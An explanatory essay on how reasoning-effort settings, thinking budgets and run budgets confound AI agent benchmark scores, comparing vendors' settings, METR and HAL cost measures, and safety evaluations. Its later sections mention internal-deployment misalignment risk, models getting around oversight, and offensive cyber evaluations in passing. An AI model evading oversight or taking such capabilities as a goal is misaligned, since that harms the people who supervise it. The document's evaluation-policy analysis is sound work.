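# Reasoning effort and thinking budgets as a confound in AI agent scores

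## How thinking settings and compute budgets work

Reasoning effort and thinking budgets are settings that control how much computation a language model uses while it works on a task, which researchers call test-time compute or inference compute. Developers offer these settings so that customers can trade quality against cost and speed. They also affect benchmark scores, including those of agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. An agent's score therefore describes a model in one configuration, meaning its effort setting, its budgets, the number of attempts it had, and its harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and decides when a run stops.

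Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. With effort at "high" the model solved 76 tasks. At "xhigh", the next setting up, it solved 73. One laboratory could publish 85% and another 82%, both under the name GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither would have made a mistake, because they would have measured two configurations. (Chance may explain the gap itself. Each task ran once per setting, and the move to xhigh lost eight tasks and gained five. But both scores would be just as correct if the gap were thirty points.)

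### Tokens, calls and the agent's loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it answers, a reasoning model also generates reasoning tokens, or thinking tokens, in which it works through the problem. OpenAI doesn't show these tokens to customers of its programming interface, but it charges for them as output, and they take up room in the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once). A single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

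An agent makes many such calls. The harness sends the model the task, and the model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command that runs a program's tests. The harness executes the command, appends the result to the history, and calls the model again with the whole history. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops the run.

Because every call processes the history again, total input grows faster than the number of calls. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, ten calls process 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 input tokens, and twenty calls process 420,000, nearly four times as many. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, more effort raised the average number of calls per run from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average charge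 for input from $0.17 to $0.60. Much of the added cost of a higher effort setting can therefore come from input rather than reasoning tokens.

### The four controls

Reasoning effort is a label, such as "low" or "high", that a tester attaches to a request to make the model reason more or less, without fixing a token count. Sun and colleagues concluded that it acts more like a multiplier on computation than like an allowance, because higher settings generally cost more even on tasks that a model could solve at every level. In an agent, the multiplier applies to each model call in the loop. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Effort*, the setting affects every token that a Claude model writes, including tool calls, and lower effort means fewer and terser tool calls. Anthropic, on its recent models, and OpenAI, according to *Using GPT-6*, let users change effort partway through a conversation,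 so "high" in a results table may not describe the whole run.

A thinking budget is a numerical cap on the reasoning tokens in one call. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept one. Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives a range of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the developer sets no budget, the model adjusts how much it thinks, up to 8,192 tokens.

The thinking budget is easily confused with the limit on total output, a hard limit that covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. When an OpenAI model hits that limit, the response is marked incomplete, possibly before the model has written any visible text. A tester who raises effort but not the output limit can cut off answers that would have been right, and the resulting score will look like evidence that more thinking hurts performance. OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and outputs. Anthropic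 suggests starting from 64,000 when Claude Opus 5 runs at its two highest settings.

A run budget caps the tokens, money, time or turns that an agent may use over an entire attempt, which none of the settings described so far do. The harness usually enforces it. Effort affects how many calls fit within a run budget. With a budget of a million output tokens, an agent that writes 5,000 tokens per call gets 200 calls, while one that writes 20,000 gets only 50. Anthropic describes xhigh as a setting for tasks of over 30 minutes with token budgets in the millions, so testing it under a tight run budget doesn't match its intended use.

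A run budget can also limit the number of rounds of work. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote control programs for simulated robots and revised them after seeing how the programs failed. Claude Opus 5, set to high effort throughout, reached 41% success with its first programs, 62% after one round of revision and 81% after two. Each round provided new evidence about the failures as well as more computation, so the rise can't be attributed to computation alone.

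The remaining control is the number of attempts that run in parallel, together with a rule for turning them into one result. The rule matters a great deal. Mean@k is the average success rate over k attempts, so extra attempts make the estimate steadier without pushing it up. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

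pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5 and four attempts, pass@4 is about 94%, while the expected mean@4 is still 50%. Over a whole benchmark, the gap can be anywhere from zero to that large. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both measures, however many attempts it gets. Converting a published pass@k into a single-attempt score therefore requires the results for the individual tasks. Sun and colleagues used both measures for their non-agentic benchmarks, with ten attempts per problem on a mathematics contest and four on a set of graduate-level science questions. They used pass@k to decide whether a model had solved a question and mean@k to measure its overall performance.

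Pass@k also assumes that a grader can identify the successful attempt. An agent on a real job often has no such grader, so its developer needs a way to choose an attempt without the answer key, such as a majority vote or a program that ranks the candidates. Vendors also sell modes that do more work for each answer. OpenAI's pro mode is set separately from the effort level, so "GPT-5.6 Sol at high" can refer to a run with pro mode on or off.

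### From token budgets to effort labels

Test-time compute became prominent in how developers present their models in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 and reported that the model's accuracy rose as it spent longer reasoning. During 2025, Google and Anthropic let developers set thinking budgets in tokens, while OpenAI let them choose from labeled effort levels.

Anthropic and Google have both moved from numeric thinking budgets to effort labels. Anthropic introduced an effort setting with Claude Opus 4.5, first as a beta feature whose request header, reproduced in LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, is dated 24 November 2025. With Gemini 3, Google replaced token counts with a "thinking level". Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was recommending effort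 in place of the numeric budget, which it had marked for removal. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, some newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, return an error if a request sets a manual thinking budget. They use adaptive thinking instead, in which the amount of reasoning varies with the request and the effort label raises or lowers it. Testers can therefore no longer allot two of these models the same number of thinking tokens per call.

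The table lists settings that the three vendors document for some of their current models. The Gemini entries date from mid-September 2026 and the others from October and November. GPT-6 Astra has the same five levels as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Effort or thinking levels | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
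| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

### Why the labels are not units

Vendors use many of the same names for effort settings, but no name stands for a fixed number of tokens, either across vendors or from one version of a model to the next. For example, "high" is the top setting for Gemini 3.8 Flash but the middle of five for Claude Opus 5.5.

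In *Caution*, Mühlbacher (2026) reports that when his company, FutureSearch, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on web research at low effort, the model seemed to ignore the system prompt's instructions to reason thoroughly. The problem went away at medium effort. He attributes this to a difference between vendors. In his account, OpenAI's and Google's effort settings mainly limit how much a model thinks, while Anthropic's also affects how many tool calls it makes and how carefully it cross-checks what it finds. Anthropic's documentation agrees with the part about Claude, but the contrast is probably too sharp, since GPT-5.6 Sol also made about twice as many tool calls at higher effort in the SWE-Bench Pro runs. The setting seems to change how an agent goes about the task, whatever the vendor intends it to do.

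The amount of thinking and the performance behind a label can also change between model versions. Anthropic warns that a level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and tells developers to test the settings again. It also writes that the lower settings of Claude Fable 5 often beat the xhigh setting of earlier models. OpenAI advises developers who move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to try both their current setting and one level lower. A news item, *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks*, attributes to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 the claim that low effort beat the maximum setting of previous Claude models on SWE-Bench Pro. This report should be treated with some caution, because it also describes a tier above "max" that Anthropic's documentation does not list.

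Defaults also change between models, which affects testers who never touch the setting. OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort, and GPT-5.1 defaulted to none, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an unchanged test script would run the newer model one level lower. Claude Opus 4.7 defaulted to high in the programming interface but, as Anthropic announced in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, to xhigh in its coding product.

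The amount of thinking a tester requests can differ from the amount that takes place. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Claude still reasons at low effort about problems that are hard enough. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any setting. Numeric budgets don't fix the amount of thinking either. Google Cloud describes its thinking budget as a soft limit, and a model may use less than its budget. Google Cloud's sample code sets a budget of 1,024 tokens for solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and the example responses show between 885 and 908 thinking tokens. If a model would use fewer than 4,000 tokens on a problem, changing its budget from 4,000 to 32,000 may have no effect.

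Turning thinking off does not reliably stop a model from reasoning either. With a budget of zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash may still include text that resembles reasoning in its answers. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, used more computation with effort at "none" than at "low" on tasks that it solved at every setting. It averaged 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and the runs at "none" cost 4.58 times as much. Vendors' interfaces return the number of tokens that a response used, so testers can make scores much easier to interpret by publishing that number next to the effort setting.

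### How a setting becomes a confound

A confound is a factor that varies along with the thing under study and also affects the outcome, so a comparison mixes the two effects. Here the thing under study is the difference between two models, and the confound is the configuration. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 50 | 62 |
| Model Y | 55 | 58 |

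Suppose that X leads Y by 4 points when both run at high effort, and Y leads X by 5 when both run at medium. If X's developer publishes its high-effort score of 62 and Y's developer publishes its medium-effort score of 55, readers will conclude that X is better by 7 points.

No single amount can be subtracted from X's score to correct for its extra effort, because the amount depends on the setting at which the two models are compared. At medium, X would score 12 points lower and trail Y by 5, so its 7-point lead splits into 12 points from effort and −5 from the model. At high, Y would score 3 points higher and trail X by 4, so the same lead splits into 3 points from effort and 4 from the model. Both splits are correct, but Y is the better model under the first and X is better under the second.

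A fixed correction would work only if effort raised every model's score by the same amount, but the two models here respond differently (statisticians call this an interaction). Subtracting an average correction of 7.5 points would lower X's score from 62 to 54.5 and make the models look practically tied, which they aren't at either setting. A tester couldn't safely use a correction from a different benchmark either, because the gains there may differ in size. Finding the right figure for X at medium requires running X at medium, which makes a correction unnecessary. Matching the labels doesn't fully solve the problem if X and Y come from different vendors, because "medium" may mean quite different amounts of computation for each.

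Chen and colleagues remark that Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 began the robotics tasks almost level, at 43–45% success before any feedback. The Opus 5 figure is from runs at xhigh effort. At low effort, its first programs succeeded 57% of the time, so using that setting in the comparison would have put Opus 5 well ahead of the other three. Nearly all of the 12-point difference comes from one of the five tasks, inserting a USB-C plug, where the first programs succeeded 60% of the time at low and never at xhigh, so it is weak evidence that low effort suits Opus 5 better. Some of the xhigh runs also used an earlier wording of the agent's instructions, which slightly confounds the comparison between the two effort settings.

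## The case for comparing models at equal budgets

The invented models X and Y swapped ranks when the effort setting changed, and neither ranking was wrong. One solution is for testers to give both models the same budget, because a score cannot be compared without knowing its budget. Better still, testers could run each model at several budgets and publish a capability curve, which plots an agent's score against the computation it was allowed to use. Readers could then compare the models at whatever budget interests them.

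The argument is strongest where more computation can raise a score almost without limit. ARC Prize runs contests on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that, with no limit on computation, a contestant could solve the puzzles by searching through candidate programs by brute force, which wouldn't be very expensive for someone with access to a data center. Retrying can have a similar effect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, quotes an example from *AI Agents That Matter*, by Sayash Kapoor and others, in which the score of AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. It's hard to say which of these is AlphaCode's "real" score, and quoting the 30% without mentioning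 the million retries omits most of the explanation for it.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that performance depends more and more on test-time compute as models improve. Single-number benchmarks, he says, therefore obscure both what the models can do and trends that matter for safety. In an interview that The Transcript Desk reproduces in *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he says that reporting a single number clearly stopped making sense once reasoning models arrived, and that the practice survives because people expect it. He wants developers to evaluate models with performance-versus-compute curves, and he praises ARC Prize for moving quickly to plotting results against compute or cost.

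Brown also wants developers to revise their benchmarks and safety policies to account for realistic high-compute use. In *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) puts the typical budget of a safety evaluation below $100 and adds that a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. Few testers could afford to run a whole suite of tests at that level. Brown calls for evaluations that project performance at higher compute, which is a reason to prefer curves of score against budget to scores at a single matched budget. Comparing two models at $100 each may be fair, but it doesn't show how either would perform at $1,000.

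### GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.5

In a June 2026 article, Brown used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, as his example. The gap between them looks small when each runs at its maximum but large when both use the same number of tokens.

A large difference in efficiency can almost disappear from a table of best scores, because a model close to its best score needs a great many tokens for each further point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports SWE-Bench Pro scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, and claims that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it used half as many, and that GPT-5.4 loses 5 points whenever its token count halves. If GPT-5.4 were limited to the number of tokens GPT-5.5 used, it would score 52.7%, and the gap would be 5.9 points instead of 0.9.

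The launch table does show the improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the score rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. According to thezvi, in *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI also claims better performance at any given number of tokens on that benchmark and on Expert-SWE, its internal test of long coding tasks. That claim covers the whole curve of score against tokens, so it is much more informative than a comparison of two best scores.

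Brown's example depends on measuring the budget in tokens. OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, so at equal dollars the older model would get more tokens and the gap would shrink. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 needs few enough tokens to make up for its higher price. That may well be right for most customers, but it's a separate claim, and testing it requires a separate curve with dollars on the horizontal axis.

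### What to measure on the curve

In a July 2026 note, METR classifies the measures a tester could take from such curves. It writes s(x) for the score an agent reaches after using an amount x of money, tokens or time. Another pair of invented models will show how the measures differ. Model A costs $1 per million tokens and model B costs $4.

| | 1 million tokens | 4 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
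| Model A | 50, for $1 | 60, for $4 |
| Model B | 55, for $4 | not tested |

Testers usually pick a budget x and report the score s(x) at that budget. B leads A by 55 to 50 when each gets a million tokens, but A leads by 60 to 55 when each gets $4. Both comparisons use equal budgets, so saying that the budgets were matched is incomplete without naming the unit. METR considers a score at one budget sufficient for most purposes if scores level off at a fairly low expenditure, because the choice of budget then hardly matters. If scores keep rising, the result depends on the budget the tester picked, and the ranking may too.

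A tester who doesn't want to defend a particular budget can raise it until more computation adds little, then report the resulting score. METR did this in the paper that introduced its time horizons, setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. This approach works only if scores reach a plateau, and someone must decide how small a gain counts as one. A's two scores give no sign that it has reached a plateau.

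Testers can also fix a target score and report the lowest expenditure that reaches it. If A gains the same number of points with each doubling of its tokens, its 10-point gain between 1 million and 4 million tokens works out to 5 points per doubling, so it reaches 55 at 2 million tokens, or $2. B reaches 55 with at most 1 million tokens, which cost $4. This measure suits questions about falling costs, but it has no finite value for a model that can't reach the target. It would capture progress fully only if each new model reached every score at the same fraction of its predecessor's cost. METR sees some reason to think that new models make their largest difference at high expenditures, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. If so, a cost ratio measured at an easy target would miss that difference.

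When scores don't level off, the tester can report how steeply they rise with the budget. If each doubling of the budget adds a similar number of points, the tester can report that number, which is 5 for A. If the curve follows a power law, the natural figure is the elasticity, the percentage change in score for a one percent change in budget. For A it is log(60/50) / log(4), or about 0.13. Sometimes neither pattern fits. Steepness also doesn't show how high the scores are, since a much weaker model that climbs from 5 to 15 between 1 million and 4 million tokens gains as many points per doubling as A.

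METR warns that a curve of success probability may flatten near the top even when the gain there is valuable, because going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One remedy is to plot −log₁₀(1 − p), the "number of nines", which turns 90% into 1 and 99% into 2.

The last of these measures puts a price on computation. If U(s, x) is the value to the user of getting score s for expenditure x, the expenditure-adjusted score ŝ satisfies

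U(ŝ, 0) = max over x of U(s(x), x)

The adjusted score ŝ is the score that, if it were free, would be as good as using the agent at its best budget. If a dollar is worth 2 points, so that U = s − 2x, then A is worth 50 − 2 = 48 at $1 and 60 − 8 = 52 at $4, while B is worth 55 − 8 = 47. A's adjusted score is therefore 52, considering only the budgets in the table. If a dollar is worth 5 points, A's best budget drops to $1 and its adjusted score to 45. This method gives each model a single number that takes cost into account, but the number is useful only to people who accept the exchange rate. A company that answers customer complaints and a state-funded attacker will not accept the same one.

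The budget also matters for the measures in METR's note that compare agents with people. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR describes it as based on pass-or-fail results at a fixed agent expenditure, so time horizons from different budgets are no easier to compare than raw scores from different budgets. The expenditure horizon instead uses the whole curve of performance against spending. It is the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as a human given the same sum. It has no finite value if the agent beats people at every level of spending, and it becomes unstable when the agent and human curves have similar slopes.

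### Tokens, dollars or hours

A token count doesn't change when a vendor changes its prices, and anyone with the logs can check it. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests many agents in one common system, reports that providers count tokens in different ways. A token from a large model also generally takes more computation than one from a small model, which may be why B costs four times as much as A. Giving both models the same number of tokens therefore generally lets the larger one use more computation.

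Measuring budgets in dollars roughly deals with this, since prices tend to reflect what a model costs to run. Dollars also combine input and output tokens into one figure and allow comparisons with a human's pay. thezvi argues that tasks matter, not token counts, and that a customer can't easily tell from token counts which model is cheaper. But prices change. Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. If B's vendor made the same cut, B would score 55 for 80 cents, more than A scores for a dollar, although neither model had changed. A model can also have several prices at once. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 at half the standard rate for batch work and at 2.5 times the standard rate for priority processing, so the same tokens can cost five times as much.

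The choice of unit affects results. Kapoor and colleagues drew two Pareto frontiers for each benchmark, one for accuracy against cost and the other for accuracy against token count. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks they ran it on, but on the cost frontier in only one.

Waiting customers care about wall-clock time, but it is the hardest of the three to reproduce. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their own timings may be unrepresentative, because they ran so many evaluations at once that providers' rate limits could have slowed the agents down. Testers can also pay for speed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a Fast mode generates GPT-5.5's tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price, so the same model can do more work in an hour. Time limits also favor parallel attempts, which Brown describes as quicker but less compute-efficient. Ten agents working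 side by side for an hour use ten hours of computation but only one hour of wall-clock time.

It is probably best to record usage in tokens and compare models in dollars. If testers publish input and output token counts separately, along with the prices and their date, readers can recalculate the cost later. Kapoor and colleagues come close to this: they used the prices of 24 September 2025 and made them easy to update. Both measures are incomplete if they cover only the model. An agent that tries to speed up a program may run large experiments, and METR argues that the budget should ideally include the cost of those experiments.

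### Leaderboards that report cost

ARC Prize made cost a required part of its reports when it tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the model scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% in a much more expensive configuration. Only the lower score qualified for the leaderboard.

ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and uses a line to join the points for one model at different reasoning levels. These lines are capability curves of a sort, but their points are effort settings, so each line covers only the range of settings the vendor offers. The plot still leaves out any system that cost more than $10,000 to run, so it can't show the very high budgets that worry Brown. For some unreleased models, ARC Prize has had to estimate costs from the prices of other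 models.

Its contests use much smaller budgets, giving entrants $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the top score in the 2025 contest, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as 24% at $0.20 per task. The difference in cost alone shows that this result and o3's 87.5% are not directly comparable, and they also come from different sets of puzzles.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers agent tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. For its 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They recorded accuracy, cost, tokens, effort setting and harness. An agent is on their cost frontier if no cheaper agent, or mixture of agents, does as well. A mixture might send 30% of the tasks to one agent and 70% to another, which gives a cost and an accuracy between theirs. The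 most expensive agent to run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A ranking by accuracy alone would omit the cost difference, which readers need to decide whether the extra three points are worth the money.

HAL tested each model at no more than two effort levels, which gives a point or two per model and not really a curve. It has also fallen behind, and the project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, announces a pause in adding new models. *HAL* also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in a harness built on Claude Code than in the team's previous one, though corrections to the grading explain part of the gain. Equal budgets don't remove a difference like that, so a tester still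 has to decide how to handle the harness.

Developers have started to describe their models in these terms too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), claims that GPT-5.6 Sol beats earlier and competing models "with fewer tokens and at lower estimated cost".

### What a shared budget can distort

Even an equal budget can be far too small. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, every model scores zero on a task that needs 10 million, while a task that needs 200,000 is unaffected. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it most understates the ability of whichever model would have done best on them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a 2.5-million-token cap when it estimated, in February 2026, that the length of cybersecurity task that frontier models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

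AISI had a sensible reason for the cap. According to a passage that METR quotes, the models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. But this means the cap keeps an easy test difficult, and the resulting horizon describes what agents can do within the cap. That's fine for comparing models with one another, but it shouldn't be read as the length of task they can manage with a larger budget. A curve of score against budget, which AISI has also published in some cases, at least lets readers see the problem, because a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested shows that the tester stopped too soon.

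Another objection is that an agent may work differently depending on the budget it expects. METR's note makes the comparison with a person, who goes about a problem differently when expecting to work for a day than for a week. This affects how testers should draw the curve. They can start one long run and record the score as it passes 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, or they can start a separate run for each budget, which uses more tokens. The single run can understate a model's performance at small budgets, because an agent that expects 4 million tokens might sensibly spend the first million reading the code, while an agent with only a million would have submitted something by then. METR recommends telling agents both their budget and the scoring rule, though it considers the size of the effect in practice unclear.

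Once an agent knows its budget, the test also measures how well it manages that budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems to solve under one shared allowance, which the models could see. The researchers then used each model's results on single problems to work out, with hindsight, the best way to divide the allowance. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, the hindsight division beat the model's actual average score in 71 and tied in the other. With a tight budget, the models most often missed solvable problems because they had used the allowance on others. With a looser one, they more often stopped after partial progress. No model could be expected to match the hindsight division, but models with nearly the same general ability differed greatly in how far they fell short of it, so budgeting seems to be a partly separate skill.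 A score that includes this skill is useful to someone who plans to run agents on a fixed allowance, but not to someone who wants to know the hardest problem a model can solve.

Wang and colleagues also object to giving every model the same absolute budget, because it puts more pressure on models that usually write more. They set each model's allowance at 20% or 80% of what it uses without a limit. This makes sense for studying how models divide up an allowance, but ranking models this way would reward waste. At the 20% level, a model that normally uses 10 million tokens would get 2 million, and a model that does the same work with 1 million would get 200,000. Heavy token use costs money and takes time, and a comparison ought to count it against a model.

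Testing also becomes more expensive, because a curve requires several runs where a single score requires one. Even single scores can cost too much. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Doubling the budget each time limits the extra cost. Runs at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens add up to 31 million, so even if the agent uses every token, the whole curve costs less than twice as much as its most expensive point. Anyone who wants the model's best score has to pay for that point anyway. Time is a harder limit than money because, as Brown observes, the only way to be sure what an agent will do after a month of work is to run it for a month.

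## The case for testing the strongest configuration

Matched budgets help a reader choose between two models, but safety decisions usually concern whether a single model could do something dangerous at all. Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. To conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold is to claim that it lacks some ability, and tests of modest configurations are poor evidence for that. On this view, testers should use the strongest configuration that anyone relevant to the risk could run.

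### What a failure shows

An agent that breaks into a simulated company network has shown that it can, however small its budget, but one that fails may have either lacked the ability or run out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that AISI expects would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens could not have distinguished a model that could finish the attack with a larger budget from one that could not finish it at all.

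How much a failure shows depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. Suppose also that a model with the ability would show it 20% of the time on a small budget and 90% of the time on a large one. After a failure on the small budget, the chance that the model has the ability is still

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

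so the tester has learned very little. After a failure on the large budget, the chance drops to about 9%. A success settles the question on either budget, as long as a model without the ability could never pass.

An agent can sometimes pass a task by luck. If it has a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one pass. Graders also make mistakes, so testers should check surprising successes by hand. Luck matters less when the result is useful in itself, since an attacker who finds a working exploit on the hundredth attempt can still use it.

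OpenAI has publicly distinguished between finding an ability and failing to exclude it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the higher of the two levels in its safety policy. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had gathered more evidence, run more evaluations and concluded that the model met the threshold.

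### Which actors matter

Nobody can test every possible configuration, so the natural limit is what a motivated actor could afford. Brown's example was a state that could easily spend $10 million on inference, which is 100,000 times the cost of a $100 safety evaluation.

An attacker may need only one success, so the model doesn't have to perform well on average. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies this point to the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If good performance requires a lot of inference, stolen weights are worth less to a thief who wants to run the model at scale, who must still pay for the computation. A thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about biological weapons, can pay for that much inference, so more models become good enough for that purpose.

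The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model. The policy's example is a program with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top programs. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, $1 million buys a trillion tokens. The team would have other expenses, but even a tenth of that amount is far more than a cap of 2.5 million or 50 million tokens.

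The other actor is the developer, which can run models it hasn't released, lift the token limits it sets for customers, and run more attempts in parallel than any of its products offer. This extra capability matters little for many misuse risks, because the developer isn't the attacker, but for automated AI research it matters more than anything a customer could do, because the developer would be doing the research.

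A developer may also have good reason to spend far more on one task than a customer would. A better training method can make every later training run cheaper, so finding one could be worth a million dollars of inference. Ord expects extra inference to help most where a program can verify the solution, as in some mathematics and programming. This includes parts of AI research, such as making code run faster. Extra inference probably helps less with choosing what to work on, where feedback may take months.

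The results of expensive runs can also become training data. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1. If this works well, an ability that one model shows only in a very expensive configuration could appear in the next model in ordinary use. Ord warns that policymakers would then know less about the most capable models, because much of the inference would happen inside the laboratories.

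Developers treat internal use as a risk of its own. Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, that certain kinds of misalignment are less likely to lead to catastrophe through external use than through internal use. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes growing risks from increasingly capable systems, including risks in developing and testing them internally. Internal use is already extensive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes heavy spending on internal computation for AI research and Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has disputed parts of the list.

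But even a developer has a limited number of chips. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. A developer could use such a configuration on a few important problems, but could hardly replace its whole research staff with it. Testing the strongest configuration shows the hardest problem the model can solve, but estimating how much research the developer could automate also requires knowing how much inference each problem takes.

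### What current policies require

The policies discuss this as elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to adopting the argument. OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate what an adversary could extract from a model, and commits to using "the highest-capability tier of system settings", a version of the model that rarely refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds" (harnesses). OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use.

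The framework's section on measuring capabilities doesn't specify how many tokens, dollars or hours a test should allow. A tester could set effort to max, stop each run at 2.5 million tokens and plausibly claim to have used the highest tier of settings. The wording also fits misuse better than research automation, because it refers to "threat actors attempting to misuse the model". The framework covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier, but the section doesn't specify that OpenAI should test them with the computation its own researchers could use.

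Under the framework's self-improvement threshold, a model can reach the Critical level by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI measures this in wall-clock time and sets no limit on cost, so a developer could spend heavily on parallel computation to help its model reach the threshold. A test on a small budget would be a poor guide to whether the model could reach it with that spending.

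OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a California law. In it, OpenAI repeats that elicitation gives a lower bound, and adds that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. The sections on risk assessment give no compute budget. The framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for risks from models getting around oversight.

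Anthropic takes a different approach in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But its threshold for automated AI research includes a cost limit. A model can cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)".

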